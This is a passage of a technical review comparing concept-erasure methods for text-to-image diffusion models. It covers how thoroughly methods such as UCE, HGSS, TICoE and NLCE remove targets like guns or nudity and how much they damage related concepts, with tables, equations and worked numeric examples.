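| SPM | 32–35% | 53–55% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 31–34% | 53–56% |
| AdvUnlearn | 25% | 55–57% |

Methods that removed more did not always do more damage. RECE removed the most and still preserved more than every method except UCE, while SPM did worst on both counts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 gave almost the same results for the four methods tested on them.

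Removal worked best on prompts close to the target and less well on more distant ones. In one example, all the methods stopped drawing a bird for the prompt "a bird" but still drew one for "a red bird". Among the concepts that should have been kept, those closest to the target were damaged most. After "cup" was removed, cups appeared in at most about 10% of pictures, but the rate for wine glasses also fell, from 91% to between 41% and 48%.

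Some objects seem easy to remove partly because the generator often failed to draw them even before unlearning. CLIP recognized forks in 37% of the original model's pictures and teddy bears in 97%. After UCE, those figures fell to 9.5% and 34.7%. UCE therefore removed about three quarters of the forks and two thirds of the teddy bears, a much smaller difference than the final figures suggest.

### Removal spreads by similarity

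The way UCE edits the model helps to explain both the missed versions and the damaged neighbours. It changes a matrix W that turns a word's embedding into the value that cross-attention passes to the picture. In the simplest case there is one target c, one anchor a and nothing to protect. The smallest change that makes the model respond to c as it did to a is then

$$\Delta = \frac{(Wa - Wc)\,c^{\top}}{\|c\|^2}, \qquad\text{so for any other text } x: \quad \Delta x = (Wa - Wc)\,\frac{c \cdot x}{\|c\|^2}.$$

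Every text receives the same shift, scaled by its similarity to the target. Suppose "car" has the embedding (1, 0), "red car" (0.8, 0.6) and "bus" (0.7, 0.71). The edit then gives "red car" 80% of the shift and "bus" 70%, even though only the red car is a car. UCE counters this with a list of concepts to protect. But Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, point out that such a list is finite and an edit can still disturb everything outside it.

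In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for a trained method. After they removed the style "Abstractionism", the model was less reliable at drawing styles whose text embeddings were more similar to that word's.

### Removing a category by its name

A single category name could replace a long list of target prompts, but removing "vehicle" hardly worked. After removing the word, Saha and colleagues requested cars, red cars, large trucks and so on. CLIP still recognized a vehicle in 92% to 95% of the pictures, depending on the method, compared with 96% before removal. In seven of the 11 categories, no method brought the figure below 80%.

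In the example pictures, the methods suppressed "food" when a prompt used that word, but they still drew a large pizza. This fits the formula for UCE, which changes "pizza" only to the extent that its embedding resembles that of "food".

The methods did better on kitchen items, which fell from 95% to 59–66%, and on the "indoor" category, which fell from 86% to 57–62%. However, a developer would probably not choose "indoor" as a target for books, scissors and toothbrushes, because it names a place rather than a kind of object.

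### An adjective in the target

Adding an adjective to the target should narrow the removal, but in the examples Saha and colleagues show, it often removes the attribute from other objects. After "red car" was removed, a request for a red bus produced a white one. After "blue couch" was removed, none of the methods could draw a blue chair, and after "green broccoli" was removed, none could draw a green handbag.

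Under the conjunction reading, all of these objects should have survived. The loss of blue chairs along with blue couches fits the list reading better, in which either property is enough for removal. But shared adjectives don't explain every loss, since removing "large bed" also made it hard for the model to draw a red clock. These examples are individual pictures, and the published averages do not separate neighbours that share the target's adjective from those that share its noun.

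### Attributes that move to another object

Attribute leakage occurs when an attribute of the removed object appears on something else. Saha and colleagues tested it with prompts that name two objects and give an attribute only to the target, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The attribute appeared on the second object in about 35% of the pictures before removal and in 52% to 62% afterwards, with UCE leaking least and SPM most.

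A plausible cause is that the removal changes how the model responds to "couch" but leaves "blue" in the prompt. "Blue" still receives attention, so its value still affects some part of the image. When the prompt included a wooden bench and a bird, the attention maps showed "wooden" shifting from the bench to the bird, and the model generated a wooden bird.

Leakage depended on the kind of attribute. The figures below cover four of the methods, with CLIP as the judge.

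| Attribute | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 55% | 67–76% |
| Colour | 20% | 46–50% |
| Material | 30% | 40–60% |

Size has the highest figures, but more than half of the second objects already matched the size word before any removal. A "large" donut is hard to define, so a judge may accept most donuts. Colour is easier to check, and colour leakage more than doubled.

Leakage can also occur when the removal fails. In one test on "a large couch and a donut", the large couch still appeared in 58% to 68% of the pictures, but the share with a large donut rose from about 32% to between 74% and 84%.

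The test prompts don't specify the second object's colour, so a blue plant doesn't strictly contradict them. A prompt for a blue couch and a green plant would show whether leakage can override an explicit instruction. CLIP may also be unreliable at identifying which object has which colour, but the three question-answering models gave similar results.

### One at a time or all at once

If "couch" as a target misses red couches and large couches, a developer could list those versions as targets. Saha and colleagues tried this with all 63 versions of an object that have at least one attribute. Removing them one after another suppressed the object much better than removing them in a single edit, which left the models still generating couches and teddy bears. After one-by-one removal, none of the models generated a teddy bear, but those edited with RECE and MACE still generated things that looked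 like couches.

Repetition could produce this, as an example with invented numbers shows. All 63 phrases contain "couch", so each edit weakens the model's response to that word again. If every edit leaves 90% of the response, 63 edits leave 0.9⁶³, or about 0.1%. The effect also compounds for words the edits don't target. If each edit leaves 99% of the response to "chair", only 53% remains after all 63.

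The published comparison covers only how often the target still appears, so it doesn't show what happened to the chairs. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on both the target and the content meant to remain when they removed 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the share of pictures in which a question-answering model could identify the person.

| Method | Removed celebrities | Other celebrities |
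|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 23.0% | 12.9% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CEASE (Wu and colleagues' method) | 3.5% | 65.9% |

UCE and RECE removed every target because they had ruined the generator, which produced black images or noise even for unrelated scenes. Erasing SEE's 63 couches is a different task from erasing 100 celebrities, and SEE's models, edited one by one, may be less damaged, but a low score for the target isn't evidence of that.

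Wu and colleagues trace the damage to edits that push in the same direction. If 100 edits each shift an unrelated prompt's value by one unit, the total shift is 100 units when they all point the same way and only 10 when they are at right angles to each other. Edits that share an anchor are especially likely to point the same way, and Wu and colleagues used "person" as the anchor for every celebrity. CEASE therefore keeps every edit from changing the response to the anchor, and when it detects interference, it makes a new edit perpendicular to the main directions of the earlier ones.

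Lee and colleagues found a similar collapse with Concept Ablation, the method that trains a model to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it would to "cat". When they removed 12 styles or 12 objects one by one, the targets stayed removed, but the model lost its other abilities after a few requests. Training the original model on all the targets together preserved far more of those abilities. It also kept the weights much closer to their original values, even when both procedures used about the same number of training steps.

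In that study, training on all the targets together could reach 99% removal. The weak all-at-once results in SEE may therefore come from the methods and settings used rather than from combining targets. A method that calculates its edit in one step has to balance removing 63 targets against preserving the protected concepts, whereas a trained method can continue until the targets are gone. Joint training becomes inefficient if requests keep arriving, because each new one means repeating the earlier removals.

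Grouping related targets offers a middle course. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes a method that removes them together under a parent concept while trying to preserve the parent. That suits a developer who wants to remove several breeds of dog but keep dogs. It doesn't suit one who wants to remove 63 kinds of couch, because the parent concept, couch, is what they want to remove.

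### The limits of SEE

SEE covers objects with simple attributes that a recognition model can check. *EMMA* (2025), another benchmark for concept erasure, points out that this approach needs a ready-made hierarchy, which exists for COCO's objects but not for painting styles or facial expressions.

Even for objects, the tree's categories do not always match ordinary English. Saha and colleagues put potted plants under "furniture" and benches under "outdoor". A method that also removes benches when asked to remove "furniture" therefore loses points for damage, although many developers would want the benches gone.

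The automatic judges may also be lenient. They recognized the requested concept in about 92% of the original model's pictures, although the prompts include things like a large blue rubber giraffe. Stable Diffusion v1.5 did far worse on the simple positive prompts in NegT2IBench. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that SEE's judges give more weight to the object than to its attributes. All the generators tested were old by 2025, and nobody knows how well the percentages apply to newer ones.

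### Subtracting the target from the user prompt

Dai and colleagues responded to SEE in October 2026 with Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery (HGSS). It steers the generator by editing the embedding of each user prompt and leaves the weights alone. It builds on the method that Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Semantic Surgery*, which subtracts the target from the prompt:

$$e' = e - \rho\,[E(c) - E(\varnothing)]$$

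Here e is the embedding of the user prompt, E(c) that of the target and E(∅) that of an empty text. The score ρ estimates whether the prompt contains the target at all. It depends on α, the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the bracketed direction:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta)/\gamma}}$$

For SEE, Dai and colleagues set β to −0.12. With Xiong and colleagues' γ of 0.02, a cosine of −0.10 gives a score of 0.73, and the method subtracts 73% of the target's direction. A cosine of −0.16 gives a score of 0.12, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the prompt passes through unchanged.

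When a prompt contains several targets, Semantic Surgery joins their names with commas and encodes them as one phrase. Subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove their shared features twice and damage pictures of other birds. Suppose the first number in an embedding stands for birds in general, with "gull" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "sparrow" at (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their sum is (1.6, 0.6, 0.6), with twice as much "bird" as either word alone. Encoding "gull, sparrow" together should avoid this, because the encoder processes the words jointly. Semantic Surgery includes only the targets it detects in the prompt, whereas Safe Latent Diffusion encodes its whole list for every picture.

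Xiong and colleagues tested ten kinds of object with indirect prompts, such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an airplane. The target appeared in 2.0% of the pictures, compared with 87.2% for the original model, and the other nine objects were still generated almost as reliably as before. This version could also check the finished picture with an object detector and, if the target was still visible, generate the picture again with a new correction. Dai and colleagues switched that check off in their tests to isolate the effect of editing the text.

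### Looking up "poodle"

Similarity alone can miss members of a category, such as a poodle when the target is "mammal". HGSS therefore looks for evidence in a fixed order:

1. It checks whether a word or phrase in the prompt matches the target directly, or has the target as its main noun.
2. If not, it looks both up in WordNet, a dictionary that links each word to broader and narrower ones, and searches up to 12 links away. "Poodle" leads up to "mammal", so the method marks it for removal.
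3. For activities, it also tries related verb and noun forms.
4. For names that WordNet lacks, such as brands and styles, it falls back on CLIP similarity.

The method then subtracts the direction of the word it found, here "poodle", from the prompt's embedding. If the things to preserve are also known, it first removes the part of that direction that points towards them.

Removal is automatic when the lookup finds that a word in the prompt is narrower than the target, as "poodle" is for "mammal", because every poodle is a mammal. Broader words have to pass a separate similarity test first. If the target is "rose" and a prompt mentions a flower, automatic removal would suppress tulips too.

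HGSS ignores very general words to avoid false matches. Almost everything in WordNet is ultimately an "entity", so a car would otherwise be related to an apple. HGSS also looks up compound nouns as a whole, so it leaves "baseball bat" in place in "a baseball bat on the kitchen counter", even though "bat" alone could be a mammal. When a prompt contains both "mammal" and "poodle", HGSS avoids subtracting twice.

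### Keeping attributes on their objects

The second part of HGSS tries to stop leakage. It encodes the prompt again with the target's words replaced by blanks, which shows how the remaining words would be encoded without the target. It then moves the original prompt's embedding towards this new one, strongly at the target's position and weakly elsewhere.

During generation, HGSS adjusts the embedding three more times, at the first, 11th and 21st of 50 steps, when the layout of the picture is still forming. The adjustment minimizes

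$$\mathcal{L} = 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tgt}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}.$$

The first term compares the attention maps of an adjective and its noun, and is zero when they match. If the target is "car" and the prompt is "a yellow car and a green tree", this term keeps "green" on the tree. The second term pushes the attention maps for "green" and "tree" away from those for the rest of the prompt. The third uses CLIP to make the image less like a car as it forms, and the fourth keeps the embedding close to its starting point.

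The first two terms require an adjective on the object that should stay. The leakage prompts in SEE don't have one, so on those prompts the method probably depends mostly on its other parts.

### What each part contributed

Dai and colleagues ran SEE with neither addition, with each one alone and with both. CLIP was the judge, and all figures are percentages.

| Version | Target still appears | Subclasses still appear | Target with its attribute still appears | Attribute on the other object | Other concepts survive |
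|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 25.30 | 29.54 | 80.41 | 82.22 | 31.22 |
| With word lookup | 9.88 | 12.19 | 35.21 | 42.44 | 21.39 |
| With attribute step | 24.71 | 29.40 | 71.96 | 72.01 | 31.31 |
| With both (HGSS) | 8.08 | 10.02 | 41.44 | 38.30 | 30.04 |

The lookup accounts for most of the improvement. It reduced the share of subclasses missed from 29.54% to 12.19%, and the full method reduced it to 10.02%. The six methods that change the weights missed between 81% and 84%, but they received only the category name, whereas HGSS had access to a dictionary. They might have done much better with WordNet's list of vehicles as their targets.

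The lookup also reduced leakage more than the attribute step, which was designed for that purpose. The attribute step alone lowered leakage by about 10 points and the lookup by about 40. Together they brought it to 38.30%, close to the 35% that Saha and colleagues measured for the original model. The attribute step was still useful because the lookup had reduced survival of other concepts to 21.39%, and the attribute step brought it back up to 30.04%.

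### Where HGSS still fails

Survival of about 30% for other concepts is far below the 53% to 68% in Saha and colleagues' tests, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Dai and colleagues constructed this set of concepts differently. They also don't report how the original model does on their version, so the actual damage is unknown. The comparison with Semantic Surgery is safer, and HGSS did slightly worse on this measure.

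Prompts with two objects remain difficult. The target and its attribute still appeared in 41.44% of the resulting pictures, compared with 24.43% for RECE. Editing the prompt doesn't change what the generator has learned about cars, so other words in the prompt can still make it draw a car.

Tests on UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark of objects in painting styles, show another drawback. HGSS removed target objects more often than Semantic Surgery (94.27% against 90.16%), but recognition of the other objects fell from 98.27% to 94.63%, and of the styles in those tests from 99.15% to 95.58%.

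The miss rate also varied by category, from only 1.56% for animals to 18.97% for kitchen items and 25.45% for indoor items. Dai and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the many compound nouns in those two categories, such as "wine glass", "teddy bear" and "hair drier". The safeguard that keeps "baseball bat" when "mammal" is removed is designed to err on the side of keeping compound nouns, so it also keeps some that should be removed.

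## "Gun": how much of a concept phrases and pictures cover

HGSS can use a dictionary to identify a poodle as a mammal, but the limits of a concept like "gun" are less clear. It has to include revolvers, muskets and science-fiction plasma rifles, and exclude a camera held up to one eye. A longer list of phrases or a set of pictures might describe that range better than a single word. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, argue that text alone always describes a visual concept incompletely, and their method, Co-Erasing, adds pictures. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, combine pictures with many phrases in their method, TICoE, which they tested most thoroughly on guns.

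### Ten words against one word with pictures

Li, Xu and colleagues give two reasons for their claim. Words with no sexual meaning can still lead to nude pictures, so a list of related words can't anticipate every case. They also think visual concepts are too entangled for any finite list to separate them. To test this, they used Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) to remove nudity with one, four, seven and ten target words, and then with one word plus pictures. Hostile prompts are designed to bring the target back. A lower FID means better ordinary pictures.

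| Target | Ordinary test prompts that still produce nudity | Hostile prompts that succeed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 20.4% | 76.1% | 17.3 |
| Four words | 11.0% | 58.5% | 17.2 |
| Seven words | 4.2% | 38.1% | 17.5 |
| Ten words | 3.4% | 29.7% | 17.8 |
| One word and pictures | 4.3% | 32.6% | 23.0 |
| One word and refined pictures | 0.9% | 17.0% | 18.8 |

Their figures only partly support their conclusion that extra words soon stop helping and make the generated images worse. Ten words removed five sixths of the failures with little loss of quality, and did better in every column than one word with unrefined pictures. Only the refined pictures removed more, and their FID was slightly worse than with ten words. The comparison doesn't include ten words together with refined pictures.

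Before training, Co-Erasing uses the original model to generate 200 pictures from the prompt "a photo of nudity". At each training step, an image encoder turns one of these pictures into four vectors. The vectors pass through a second cross-attention branch, and the method adds its output to that of the text branch. ESD's formula then moves the model away from the word and the picture together. The extra branch is needed only for training, so the finished generator takes text as before.

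A picture of a church usually shows trees too, so using it to unlearn churches may also damage the model's ability to generate trees. The refinement step therefore compares the picture with the target word, using the attention formula with queries from the picture and keys and values from the word. In the published example, this picks out the cross and the Gothic windows and ignores the trees. Since the values come from the word, the result is a mixture of the word's own vectors, and the picture only sets their weights. This helps keep the trees out, but it also means the result contains less information from the picture than the method's name suggests.

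Generated pictures worked much better than real ones. With real photographs, 14.4% of the ordinary prompts still produced nudity, compared with 0.9% with generated pictures, probably because generated pictures show what the model itself associates with the word. But generated pictures can be incomplete too. Parts of some removed objects still appeared afterwards, and Li, Xu and colleagues suspect that the generated pictures hadn't shown those parts.

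### Blending three phrases

TICoE starts with a language model, GPT-5, which writes varied phrases for the target. For "church" they include "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". This differs from CoGFD's use of GPT-4, which expanded a theme into new combinations, because here every phrase should describe the same concept. Each training step then blends the embeddings e₁ to e_N of all the phrases, with new random weights:

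$$e_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

Suppose that "pistol" has the embedding (1, 0), "rifle" (0.6, 0.8) and "antique musket" (0.2, 0.9), and that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The blend is

$$0.5 \times (1, 0) + 0.3 \times (0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 \times (0.2, 0.9) = (0.72, 0.42).$$

This point lies inside the triangle formed by the three phrases. Other weights give other points in the triangle, so training covers the area between the phrases as well as the phrases themselves.

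Without the two conditions, a blend could fall outside the triangle. The weights 1.5, −0.5 and 0 add up to one, but they give (1.2, −0.4), a point beyond "pistol" on the side away from "rifle". The model could represent a hair dryer there, and training would then suppress hair dryers. If the weights are positive but add up to 1.5, say 0.5 each, the result is (0.9, 0.85), which is also outside the triangle.

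Of the two conditions, positive weights matter more in practice because TICoE normalizes every blend afterwards, which cancels any common factor in the weights. The normalization also moves the blend slightly off the triangle, as does the random noise that the method can add.

Li, Xiong and colleagues write that such a blend is guaranteed to be a valid mixture of the phrases' meanings, but the geometry guarantees only where the blend lies in embedding space. The method blends embeddings one word position at a time, so combining "gothic church" with "church tower" mixes "gothic" with "church" in the first position and "church" with "tower" in the second. Whether the model treats the result as a kind of church has to be tested.

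TICoE also generates 200 example pictures of the target. It compresses each into the grid that the diffusion model works on, adds noise, and makes copies at three quarters and half of the original size. The smaller copies lose detail but keep the outline and the surroundings. A small network compares the three sizes and adds the result to the original grid. Training then follows ESD's formula, with the blend as the text input and the enriched grid as the image input.

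The different sizes are meant to help the model separate a gun from things that have a similar shape or appear in similar scenes. However, the loss contains no cameras and no preservation term, so any protection the different sizes provide is indirect.

### The same phrases for every method

To measure that protection, Li, Xiong and colleagues introduced Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP), the share of pictures in which CLIP still recognizes something that resembles the target or appears in similar contexts. For guns, they chose phones, cameras and umbrellas.

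TICoE's advantage might come simply from having more phrases, so the supplement to *Beyond Text Prompts* reports a second test in which every method received the same phrases. The table compares this test with the main one, in which the other methods used their usual targets. TRCE, a method designed for harmful concepts, was tested only in the second. The preservation figures for the second test seem to cover only cameras, because each is a multiple of 1/63 and TICoE's equals its camera score in the main test.

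| Method | Guns remain: usual | Guns remain: shared phrases | Hostile prompts succeed: usual | Hostile prompts succeed: shared phrases | Cameras survive: usual | Cameras survive: shared phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% | 68.25% | 60.32% |
| UCE | 8% | 2% | 36% | 20% | 87.30% | 39.68% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 16% | 64% | 62% | 85.71% | 85.71% |
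| SPM | 22% | 14% | 60% | 44% | 86.43% | 63.49% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 39.68% | 30.16% |
| TRCE | – | 4% | – | 32% | – | 87.30% |
| TICoE | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 92.06% | 92.06% |

With more phrases, UCE, Forget-Me-Not and SPM drew fewer guns. But ESD, UCE, SPM and Co-Erasing preserved fewer cameras, and UCE's camera figure fell by more than half. The camera figure didn't change for Forget-Me-Not or for TICoE, which already used many phrases in the main test. UCE's drop fits the way its edit spreads to similar texts, since each added phrase also affects the texts similar to it.

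Adding pictures didn't solve the problem for Co-Erasing either. It removed every gun, but despite its refinement step it also lost more than two thirds of the cameras, the worst result in the table. TICoE nearly matched the original model, which drew a recognizable camera 92.54% of the time. All the methods had the same phrases, so TICoE's advantage must come from how it uses them, from its pictures, or from both.

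*Beyond Text Prompts* doesn't separate these explanations well. Hostile prompts succeeded 38% of the time without the blend and 16% without the different picture sizes, so both parts improve removal, but those tests include no camera figures. The number of phrases had an erratic effect. Hostile prompts succeeded 26% of the time with 10 phrases, 12% with 20, 2% with the default number (apparently 30), 20% with 40 and 22% with 50. A real optimum is unlikely to be so narrow, so the 2% may be partly luck.

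Preservation was sensitive to the settings too. Using half the usual number of pictures lowered it from 92.1% to 74.6%. Halving the weight given to information from the different sizes lowered it to 71.4%, and doubling that weight lowered it to 79.4%. The default settings scored highest on this measure among those tried, so a new concept might not do as well without similar tuning.

*A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) replaces a single keyword with varied prompts and keeps only those that reliably make the generator draw the target, as judged by a recognition model. Adding these prompts to existing methods, including ESD and UCE, improved removal, preservation and robustness. Using more phrases therefore doesn't always damage other concepts, and checking what the generator draws from each phrase may partly explain the better result.

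### The limits of testing on guns

The shared-phrase test covers only one concept, guns, which is a fairly convenient choice because guns are solid objects with many named types that a language model can easily list. The gap between TICoE and TRCE in preserved cameras is three pictures out of 63. Li, Xiong and colleagues also ran all the competing methods themselves, and Co-Erasing's developers had never tested it on guns.

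A water pistol, a cordless drill or a holster would test the boundary of "gun" more severely than cameras, phones and umbrellas do. In the main test, TICoE also did well on a closer pair, tench and goldfish. After removing the tench, it preserved 96.30% of the goldfish, compared with 75.93% for ESD and 48.15% for Co-Erasing. But that test didn't give every method the same phrases.

Nudity was harder to remove than guns. After erasure with TICoE, 8% of ordinary prompts and 42% of hostile ones still produced it. The TICoE paper measured 18% and 56% for Co-Erasing, whereas the Co-Erasing paper had reported only 0.9% and 17.0%. The two papers used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different definitions of nudity. Co-Erasing's test counted breasts, genitals, buttocks and anuses. TICoE's also counted feet, armpits and bellies, and accepted less certain detections, so an image of a clothed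 person in sandals could count as a failure only in TICoE's test.

### Several prototypes for a broad concept

"Violence" covers scenes that look quite different, such as bloodshed, gunfights and riots. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) represents such a concept with several learned directions, called prototypes. The method steers each generation without changing the model's weights.

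For each broad concept, the method begins with 400 prompts and a matching version of each without the concept. For example, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing", while the rest of the prompt stays the same. The generator makes four pictures from each version. The method then subtracts the CLIP embeddings of the pictures made without the concept from those of the pictures made with it, which resembles the first phase of Text-to-Unlearn.

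Text-to-Unlearn then averages the differences into one direction, which can fail for a broad concept. If bloodshed shifts the embedding by (1, 0) and a riot shifts it by (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either shift. Cai and colleagues instead sort the differences into 16 clusters and use the centre of each as a prototype. Because the generator accepts only text, they then train a short series of text vectors to match each centre.

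When a user enters a prompt, the method picks the prototype whose embedding is most similar to it. If the similarity is high enough, it applies negative guidance with that prototype.

On the I2P prompts, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged fell from 54.5% to 1.7% in the "sexual" category, from 40.1% to 5.8% for violence, and from 35.6% to 5.2% across all seven categories. TRCE, which changes the model's weights, did nearly as well, with 1.7% for sexual content and 5.7% overall. In tests with 1 to 128 prototypes, removal became much stronger at 16, though the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well. One prototype was enough for a painter's style and two for a cartoon character.

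Cai and colleagues also looked up the words closest to each prototype, which shows what the model associates with a concept. Four of the 16 prototypes for "sexual" represent nudity and three represent lingerie or swimwear, but another is closest to "hikers" and "bearded". Five prototypes for "illegal activity" concern graffiti, probably because captions often describe it as vandalism. Three prototypes for "hate" are close to words associated with American patriotism, including references to the national soccer team.

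These prototypes cover more than the concepts' names suggest, including some harmless content. A request for a commissioned mural or a picture of soccer fans might be similar enough to a prototype to trigger the correction. General measures of image quality wouldn't reveal this, because few ordinary test prompts ask for murals.

### Protecting the neighbours

TICoE has no explicit list of concepts to keep. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2026) builds one automatically. Its method, NLCE, searches Wikipedia titles for concepts with text embeddings similar to the target's, drops abstract or obscure ones, and ranks the rest by CLIP similarity to the target. NLCE needs no training and works during generation, so it also counts as steering.

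It multiplies the text's contribution to cross-attention by

$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F,$$

where P_F picks out the part of a vector that lies along the target's directions, and P_N does the same for the neighbours. The second term removes the target's part, and the third restores as much of it as the neighbours share.

Suppose the target, a breed of dog, lies at (1, 0), a neighbouring breed lies at (0.6, 0.8), and β and γ are both 1. Removing the target's direction alone would turn the neighbour into (0, 0.8), leaving 64% of its original strength along its own direction. The third term adds 0.6 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves the neighbour to (0.216, 1.088) and restores that strength to 100%. The target becomes (0.36, 0.48), a weaker version of the neighbour, so the protected breed also acts as an anchor.

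Two further steps find the parts of the picture that still respond to the target and blank out the model's internal signals there. The table compares NLCE with RECE, which edits the model's weights. Classifiers checked how often the removed class still appeared and how often the other classes did.

| Removed | NLCE: target remains | NLCE: others survive | RECE: target remains | RECE: others survive |
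|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetick (dog) | 0% | 75.9% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever (dog) | 16% | 79.1% | 0% | 61.5% |
| Alpine sea holly (flower) | 0% | 82.1% | 0% | 64.9% |
| Camellia (flower) | 12% | 84.2% | 0% | 70.2% |
| Ten dog breeds | 26.8% | 91.9% | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| Ten flowers | 24.4% | 91.8% | 2.0% | 11.3% |

NLCE protected neighbouring concepts but removed its targets less thoroughly. With ten targets, it left about a quarter of them in place, while RECE removed nearly all of them, along with most other breeds and flowers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. A higher β and a lower γ remove more but make the pictures worse.

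The choice of neighbours matters as well. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, also steer the generator, using a small set of concepts to keep. Their method replaces the target's direction t with

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t,$$

where the M rows of B represent the kept concepts. This shrinks whatever the target shares with them. With one kept concept at (1, 0), a target at (1, 1) and γ = 0.2, the new direction is (0.83, 5), so the method removes mainly the part that is specific to the target.

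They tested this by removing Bruce Lee and measuring how well the pictures still matched his name, where lower is better. The score was 17.19 when the six kept concepts were clearly separate from him and 22.88 when they were closely related. The close set also protected Tom Cruise less well. With very strong protection (γ of 0.1 or less), the score stayed near 30, about the same as the original model's, so Bruce Lee had hardly been removed.

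A search for neighbours of "gun" would probably return titles such as "revolver" and "rifle", and protecting them would restore part of what the developer wants to remove. The dog and flower tests avoid this problem because their targets are single breeds and species with no familiar subtypes. For guns, a developer could first exclude everything on a list of phrases like TICoE's, and then protect cameras and drills. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) instead limits how far the target can move, which is meant to preserve close relatives that are not available during training.
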